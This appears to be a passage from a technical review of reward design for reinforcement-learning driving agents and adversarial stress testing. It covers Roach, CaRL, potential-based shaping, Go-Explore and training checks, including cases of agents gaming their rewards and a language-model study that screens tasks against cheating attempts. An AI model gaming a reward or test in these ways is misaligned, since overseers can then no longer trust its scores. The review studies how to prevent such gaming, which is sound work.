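*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a car in a highway simulation became "too conservative" when its reward taught it to avoid collisions but did not encourage speed. Adding a reward for accelerating or maintaining a high speed solved the problem and also encouraged the car to overtake. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns of the same imbalance in a reward with separate terms for obstacles and for the desired speed. If the weight on speed is too small, the car drives very slowly or stops. The ego vehicles that Doreste and colleagues retrained against their adversary similarly escaped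 every crash by dropping to minimum speed.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, an earlier system from *Imitation Is Not Enough* whose reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road. If the surrounding traffic had reacted to the car, a car that never moved would have received the highest possible return. The system still learned to drive because it also trained on imitating human drivers, and because the surrounding cars replayed recorded movements and would have run into a stationary car.

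### One reward for progress

Many recent driving agents use rewards that add up terms for speed, position and direction. Roach, an agent for CARLA, is a well-known example. At each step, hand-written rules calculate a target speed and position for the car, and the reward is higher the closer the car is to those targets.

Jaeger and colleagues found that agents trained with Roach's reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green phase can soon collect this reward again. Many agents eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed more than usual when approaching a green light.

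Jaeger and colleagues propose a reward based almost entirely on the distance covered:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step $t$. The factors $p_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward when the car commits a lesser offence such as speeding. A collision or another major offence ends the episode. $T$ is an additional penalty in the final step. It is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise. The whole route is worth 100 points, so waiting at a green light earns nothing extra.

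They trained agents on both rewards with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and varied the batch size, the number of steps used in each update. The table gives the average driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with every offence.

| Reward | Batches of 256 steps | Batches of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

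The detailed guidance in Roach's reward helped when batches were small, but with large batches, agents trained on it got stuck standing still on many routes, where they kept earning the rewards for position and direction. By the end of training, they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that large batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise help an agent escape this behavior, but they did not test this explanation.

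Large batches make it practical to train on much more data. With 300 million steps and batches of 16,384, CaRL reached a driving score of 64. Roach, trained with its original settings, scored 22 and hit other vehicles almost seven times as often. A hand-written planner with special rules for the test scenarios scored higher, at 73.

CaRL's reward would fail Knox and colleagues' second check. A car that crashes halfway keeps 50 points for the distance and loses only 1, while a parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that an untrained car does not lose points for starting to drive.

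In HighwayEnv, a car that drives faster earns more in the same time, and this extra reward can make up for some crashes. In CaRL, however, a slow car that completes the route without offences earns the same 100 points as a fast one. Without discounting, the difference $f - s$ in the break-even formula is therefore zero over the whole route, and no additional crash risk is worth taking to go faster. Discounting restores some incentive to drive fast, because points earned sooner count for more.

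In nuPlan, a second simulator, every run lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route earlier. Once the route is complete, the car can earn no more reward for progress, so it has little reason to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a constant bonus for every step, which the car loses if it crashes. The same effect makes HighwayEnv's rescaled reward stricter.

The results may not carry over to the adversarial experiments, which used DQN, a Q-learning method. PPO learns from sums of the rewards the agent actually received, and Jaeger and colleagues caution that Q-learning methods might have more trouble with a reward that provides so little guidance.

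### Learning from a dense reward without optimising it

Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, argue that agents trained on dense driving rewards often exploit quirks of the reward and then do poorly at the actual task. To address this, they use the dense reward in only one part of training. Their method relies on a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next in the simulator, so that an agent can practise on the predictions.

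They first train a teacher in CARLA on a dense reward. For overtaking, this reward includes 200 points for passing the car in front, another 200 for returning to the lane, and −500 for a collision. They then freeze the teacher and train a student, whose world model has to stay close to the teacher's. The student learns its own policy from scratch, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. It never copies the teacher's actions or estimates of future reward.

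The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal without a collision, averaged over three training runs.

| Agent | Lane following, training routes | Lane following, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, dense reward | 69.5 | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.2 |
| Sparse reward alone | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Student | 92.5 | 49.5 | 93.2 | 6.2 |

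The sparse reward was almost useless on its own, so the student evidently benefited from the teacher's world model. Hindsight experience replay is a simpler remedy that relabels failed runs as successful attempts to reach wherever they ended up. For lane following, it came close to matching the student, bringing the sparse reward's success rate on new routes to 45.5 percent, but it did not help with overtaking.

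The teacher's collapse on new overtaking routes is weak evidence that it had exploited its reward. An agent that had memorised its training routes would fail in the same way, and the student's success rate also fell, from 93 to 6 percent. The training routes give better evidence of a mismatch, because there the teacher reached the goal in 95 percent of runs but completed the overtaking manoeuvre in only 71 percent. The student did both in about 93 percent.

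The student was hardly any safer than the teacher on new routes. It had 9.7 collisions per kilometre to the teacher's 10.0 in lane following, where there was no other traffic, and 27.3 to the teacher's 28.5 in overtaking.

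## Which changes to the reward or the training prevent the problem?

A designer can stop rewarding the adversary for staying close, or make it easier to learn from collisions many steps away. Potential-based shaping rewards only changes in distance, so staying near the ego vehicle earns nothing overall. Longer-lasting actions and a higher discount factor raise the value of those later collisions. Giamattei and colleagues suggested several changes to the training but tested none of them, so the evidence for most remedies comes from other tasks and simulators.

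### Paying for changes in distance

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) set out potential-based shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, which is higher the closer the state seems to be to the goal. In a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its normal reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

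An ordinary distance reward is based on the agent's current distance score at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this "direct" shaping and points out that potential-based shaping rewards improvement in the score instead.

Over an episode that ends in state $s_N$, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel:

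$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot affect the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$. If the final potential is zero, shaping therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best.

Suppose a designer uses MORLOT's distance reward as the potential, which is 5 at the start and 12 when the adversary is close to the ego vehicle. The table gives the shaping rewards for two adversaries that never collide, in a four-step episode with a discount factor of 0.9.

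| Step | Stays at the starting distance | Moves close and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 0.9 × 12 − 5 = 5.8 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.9 × 12 − 12 = −1.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| 4, when the episode ends | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 12 = −12 |
| Discounted total | −5 | −5 |

The adversary earns 5.8 points immediately for moving close to the ego vehicle, but it then loses 1.2 points for each step it stays there and the rest of the 5.8 on the last step. Under MORLOT's own reward, it would earn 41.3 points for four steps close to the ego vehicle and 17.2 for four steps at the starting distance.

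An adversary that collides also gets −5 from the shaping, plus the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, a million-point bonus received 150 steps later adds only 0.14 points to the return at the start, but that is enough to make colliding the better policy.

In lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) applies the method to a simplified version of the circling bicycle. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can gain points forever by repeating them. With a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, the move back loses an extra 3 points. The two moves together then lose 2 points, as they would without shaping.

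In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng and colleagues also prove that this form is necessary in general. Any other reward added for moving between states could change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task or the addition only rescales the original reward.

### Why the potential must be zero when an episode ends

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No later step subtracts what the last step added, so the agent keeps the final state's potential.

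Grześ (2017) shows the consequence in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that can end its episode in either of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping it receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, where γ is the discount factor. It therefore prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

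The potential must be zero in the final state of an episode, however the episode ends, even if it reaches a time limit. The same state can keep its normal potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode.

In the DQN experiment, an episode also ended when the ego vehicle overtook the adversary's car, which happened when the two were close together. If the final potential stayed at 12, being overtaken after 10 steps would add 4.2 points to the return, far more than the 0.14 points from a collision after 150 steps. A perfect optimiser might then let the ego vehicle pass.

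According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as the final potential is zero, even if the potential is wrong or designers revise it during training.

### A misleading potential still slows learning

This guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent finds it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. In the example above, moving close earns 5.8 points immediately, and the losses come later. On Left-Turn, an adversary would therefore still receive an immediate reward for steering back towards the ego vehicle and would have to learn about the later losses from experience.

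*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose Q-values start at the potentials. A poor potential therefore acts like a poor first guess. On Left-Turn, the adversary would start with higher estimates for positions near the ego vehicle than for positions on the way to the obstacle, so it would try the nearby positions first. It would then correct those estimates through experience, whereas under MORLOT's reward experience confirms them because staying close earns reward.

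The best potential would be each state's value under the best policy, and Klassen notes that learning with it would be easy. For an adversary that earns only a collision bonus, this value depends on how likely a collision is and how soon it would happen. A good estimate of collision probability should therefore be a better potential than distance, if the designer can get one.

Training can also guide the adversary's choice of actions instead of adding a distance term to the reward. Early in training, the adversary might favour actions that bring it closer to its target, and this preference would fade as training continues. Its final policy would then depend only on the collision bonus.

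### Keeping the final potential on purpose

Setting the final potential to zero has a drawback when failures are common. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that if only the goal earns a reward, all runs that miss it then have the same return. The agent therefore cannot use returns to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

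Cipollone and colleagues' solution uses two learners. The first chooses the actions and trains on a shaped reward that keeps the final potential. The second learns from the same steps but receives only the original reward. They prove that the second learner's policy converges to the best one as experience accumulates, provided its algorithm can learn from actions another policy chose, as Q-learning and DQN can. But a four-hour run may be too short for the guarantee to help, because if the first learner stays close and rarely collides, the second has few collisions to learn from.

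Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, keep the final potential without a second learner. They train language models on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a company's database from damaged files. A program scores the work after every turn, from 0 for nothing done to 1 for a complete solution. This score is the potential, and the total reward for an attempt is

$$R = \text{pass} + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

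where "pass" is 1 if the model submits a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi(s_T)$ is the score at the end.

Hu and colleagues keep the last term because their training method makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails and earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 5 percent, all the attempts would fail in 66 percent of groups of eight. They checked 24 groups on database tasks in which every attempt failed. The final potentials differed within every group, so the model could still learn which attempts had got further.

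With this reward, a successful attempt scores at least 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25. But a policy that succeeds less often can still earn more on average. For example, a policy that never succeeds but always comes very close averages almost 0.25, while one that succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts and scores zero in the rest averages only 0.125. Hu and colleagues calculate that this can happen only if the two policies' success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

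They also tried rewarding the level of the potential at every turn, much as MORLOT rewards closeness. More attempts then hit the text limit before the model submitted anything, which resembles an adversary that stays close without colliding. The comparison is limited because this version also ignored later rewards when judging each turn. In the test on 18 tasks, its average score matched the standard version's, at 0.29, but it fully solved only one task in five attempts, while the standard version solved two.

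### Paying for distance once

The shaping rewards in *TEV* add up to a single payment for the final state. Adaptive stress testing, the search for a system's most likely failure, makes such a payment directly. Its reward, which Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) describe in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, has three cases:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a collision happens} \\ -100{,}000 - 10{,}000\,d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ -M & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

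Here $d$ is the final distance between the pedestrian and the car in metres, and $M$ measures how unusual the adversary's action is. (The printed constants are negative, which with the formula's minus signs would reward failure, but the text makes clear that both are penalties.) The optional distance term helps the adversary find collisions sooner. The researchers left it out when testing a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

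Staying close earns no reward during the run, so the adversary gains nothing by postponing a collision. A run without a collision loses at least 100,000 points, even if the pedestrian ends up right beside the car. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019), runs with a collision lost an average of 134 to 236 points, depending on the search method. Runs lasted at most 50 steps, so the penalty for each action would have to average 2,000 points before a collision scored as badly as the best possible miss.

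The three methods that trained a neural network found collisions from 29, 30 and 32 of the 32 sets of starting conditions, although the method that found collisions from all 32 could try several starting points in each. Koren and Kochenderfer did not compare this reward with a distance reward given at every step.

The comparison is less clear-cut for a policy that collides only some of the time. Suppose one adversary collides in 40 percent of runs and otherwise ends 10 metres away. Ignoring the penalty on its actions, it loses 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000 points on average. An adversary that never collides but always ends 1 metre away loses only 110,000. The first would need a collision rate above 45 percent to score higher, because the penalty for a 10-metre miss is twice the penalty for a miss at zero distance. If the distance penalty were 1,000 points per metre, a collision rate above about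 8 percent would be enough.

A reward or penalty given at the end of a run also needs a discount factor that suits the run's length. Koren and Kochenderfer used 0.99, which reduces a penalty of 100,000 points 50 steps away to about 60,500. With MORLOT's discount factor of 0.9, the same penalty 150 steps away would be worth about 0.01 points.

An agent can still get stuck if every small change to its behaviour leaves it further from the goal. In a maze, for example, it may stop at a wall next to the goal because going round the wall would first take it further away. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott et al., 2019) addresses this by running the agent twice from the same start and rewarding each run for ending near the goal but far from where the other run ended. If both runs stop at the same wall, either can earn more reward by ending somewhere else. Trott and colleagues tested the method on tasks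 such as mazes and building with blocks, not on driving. On Left-Turn, an adversary that always steered back might have rediscovered the straight path to the obstacle with this method.

### Searching without a distance reward

A designer can also drop the distance term and use a search method that can handle rare rewards. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tried this in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They note that other dense rewards may also lead the search away from failures. For example, adaptive stress testing penalises unusual actions, but a well-built car may fail only after a series of them.

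Go-Explore records the points it has reached in earlier runs and the actions that led to them. It picks one of these points, repeats the actions to get back there, and then tries random actions, so it doesn't have to rediscover a promising beginning by chance. This works only if repeating the same actions leads to the same situation.

Koren and Kochenderfer tested three methods on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The table shows which of them found a collision within 100 rounds of training.

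| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty at the end | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian's start, from the middle of the car's lane | 4 metres | 6 metres | 6 metres |
| Maximum number of steps | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Found | Not found | Not found |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Found | Found | Not found |
| Go-Explore | Found | Found | Found |

The hard scenario lasts as long as the medium one but divides the time into twice as many steps. That change alone caused Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences, to fail.

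These results do not show how much the distance penalty helps, because the pedestrian's starting position changed along with it. In the easy scenario, where the most ordinary actions already led to a collision, Go-Explore did worst of the three methods and deep reinforcement learning found the most likely collisions. A distance penalty may therefore still be the better choice when reducing the distance leads toward a collision.

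After finding a collision, Koren and Kochenderfer improved it with the backwards algorithm. This algorithm trains a neural network first from the last step before the collision, then from the step before that, and so on back to the start. For all three search methods, the resulting collisions were more likely to occur.

The same procedure could help with the delayed bonus on Left-Turn. Random actions produced plenty of collisions there, so a designer could take one of those runs and start training just before the ego vehicle hits the stopped car, only a few steps from the bonus. Later rounds would start earlier in the run, before the adversary's car hits the obstacle. By then the network would have some estimate of what follows. The simulator would need to be able to restart from those moments.

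### Changes to actions, states and replay

Giamattei and colleagues suggest letting each action run for several simulator steps before the adversary chooses again, as DeepCollision does. If each action lasts 10 steps, a collision 150 steps away is only 15 decisions away. With a discount factor of 0.9 per decision, the million-point bonus is worth about 206,000 points at the start, compared with 0.14 points if the adversary decides at every step.

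If the car also repeats the small steering change in each of the 10 steps, one decision turns the steering by 0.1 instead of 0.01. The adversary can then observe the effect of its choice sooner. Random steering would also drift further, so a fair comparison needs a new random baseline with the same longer actions.

Another suggestion is to have the adversary choose whole manoeuvres, such as changing lane or overtaking, instead of small adjustments, and leave the steering and throttle to a separate controller. Doreste and colleagues' successful adversary worked this way, although it also had a different reward and a simpler simulator. A list of ordinary manoeuvres could exclude some useful tests, such as a car that hits an obstacle and blocks the lane.

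The researchers also recommend describing positions relative to the ego vehicle or the lane instead of by map coordinates, so that the network receives similar inputs in similar situations. But the obstacle on Left-Turn is fixed, so the adversary can infer its distance from the map coordinates. If the state contained only the two cars' relative positions, the adversary could not tell when it was approaching the obstacle, and a designer would have to add the obstacle's relative position.

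Prioritised replay, which Schaul and colleagues introduced, trains the network more often on stored steps where its prediction had a larger error. The network therefore trains often at first on a collision it failed to predict. Once it has learned the collision's value, the steps just before the collision have the largest errors, so training moves backwards along the path that led there.

MORLOT's large bonus could cause trouble here. Suppose the buffer holds 2,000 steps, where one is a collision with an error of a million and each of the others has an error of 10. If the chance of picking a step is proportional to its error, the collision will make up about 98 percent of picks. Raising each error to the power of 0.6 first shrinks the differences and reduces this to about a third. A smaller bonus would make the method easier to use.

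The table matches these remedies, and some from other studies, to the causes they address.

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence from driving simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close pays at every step | Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero | Untested for this problem |
| Staying close pays at every step | Pay for distance once, at the end of a failed run | Found collisions in simple tests, but without a comparison with a reward at every step |
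| Distance leads away from the collision | Drop the distance term and use Go-Explore | Found collisions in two simple scenarios |
| Small changes only make the distance worse | Reward pairs of runs for ending in different places | Untested in driving |
| The bonus is too many steps away | Raise the discount factor | Untested for this problem |
| Single actions have little effect | Longer actions or whole manoeuvres | Used successfully, but without a test of this change alone |
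| Similar situations look different to the network | Relative coordinates, including those of obstacles | Suggested but untested for this problem |
| The network seldom trains on collisions | Prioritised replay | Untested for this problem |
| Distance is a poor measure of danger | Time to collision or collision probability | No more collisions than with distance in DeepQTest's comparison of time to collision |
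| The bonus also pays for unavoidable crashes | Pay the bonus only for valid failures | Dynasto found more valid failures, but its reward differed in other ways too |

### Checks before and during training

A designer can check for the problem before training by writing two simple policies by hand, one that stays close and one that drives straight and collides, and calculating their returns. Suppose staying close earns 12 points per step for 2,500 steps, while driving straight earns 5 points per step and leads to a collision after 150 steps. The table compares the two policies under several rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9 except in the second row.

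| Reward or training change | Return from staying close | Return from colliding |
|---|---|---|
| MORLOT's reward | 120 | 50 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 1,200 | About 222,000 |
| Each action lasts 10 steps | 1,200 | About 206,000 |
| Potential-based shaping | −5 | −4.86 |
| Collision bonus only | 0 | 0.14 |

Potential-based shaping puts the two policies in the right order, but a neural network is unlikely to detect a difference of 0.14 points. Combining shaping with a discount factor of 0.99 would raise the difference to about 221,000. The designer should compare the policies using the same discount factor as in training, because adding up the points without discounting hides the problem. Under MORLOT's reward, that sum is 30,000 for staying close and about a million for colliding.

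Hu and colleagues automate similar checks for their computer tasks. They accept a task only if 14 attempts to cheat all score zero and the potential keeps rising along a known correct solution. For an adversary, the second check would involve replaying a known collision to see whether the distance reward keeps rising. If the reward falls for much of the replay, as it would when the car in front has to speed up before braking, distance is a poor guide to that collision.

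During training, the designer should record the distance reward and the collision bonus separately. With MORLOT's values, one collision every 10,000 steps adds an average of 100 points per step, about eight times the average distance reward. A graph of the total can therefore hide a large change in how close the adversary stays. Recording the discounted return is also useful because the network learns to predict it.

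Plotting distance and collisions over time would reveal a pattern like the one on Left-Turn. Giamattei and colleagues averaged the distance over 10-minute windows and across all 20 runs. A designer who sees the distance shrink without a rise in collisions can stop early and inspect the recorded paths.

The random baseline needs the same actions and the same time as the trained adversary and, as the replication of MORLOT showed, the same method of detecting collisions. The comparison also needs many runs. On Straight, the area under the curve of collisions over time was 0.38 for the DQN and 0.19 for the random baseline, but the differences between the methods on this measure were not statistically significant even with 20 runs of each (*p* = 0.11).
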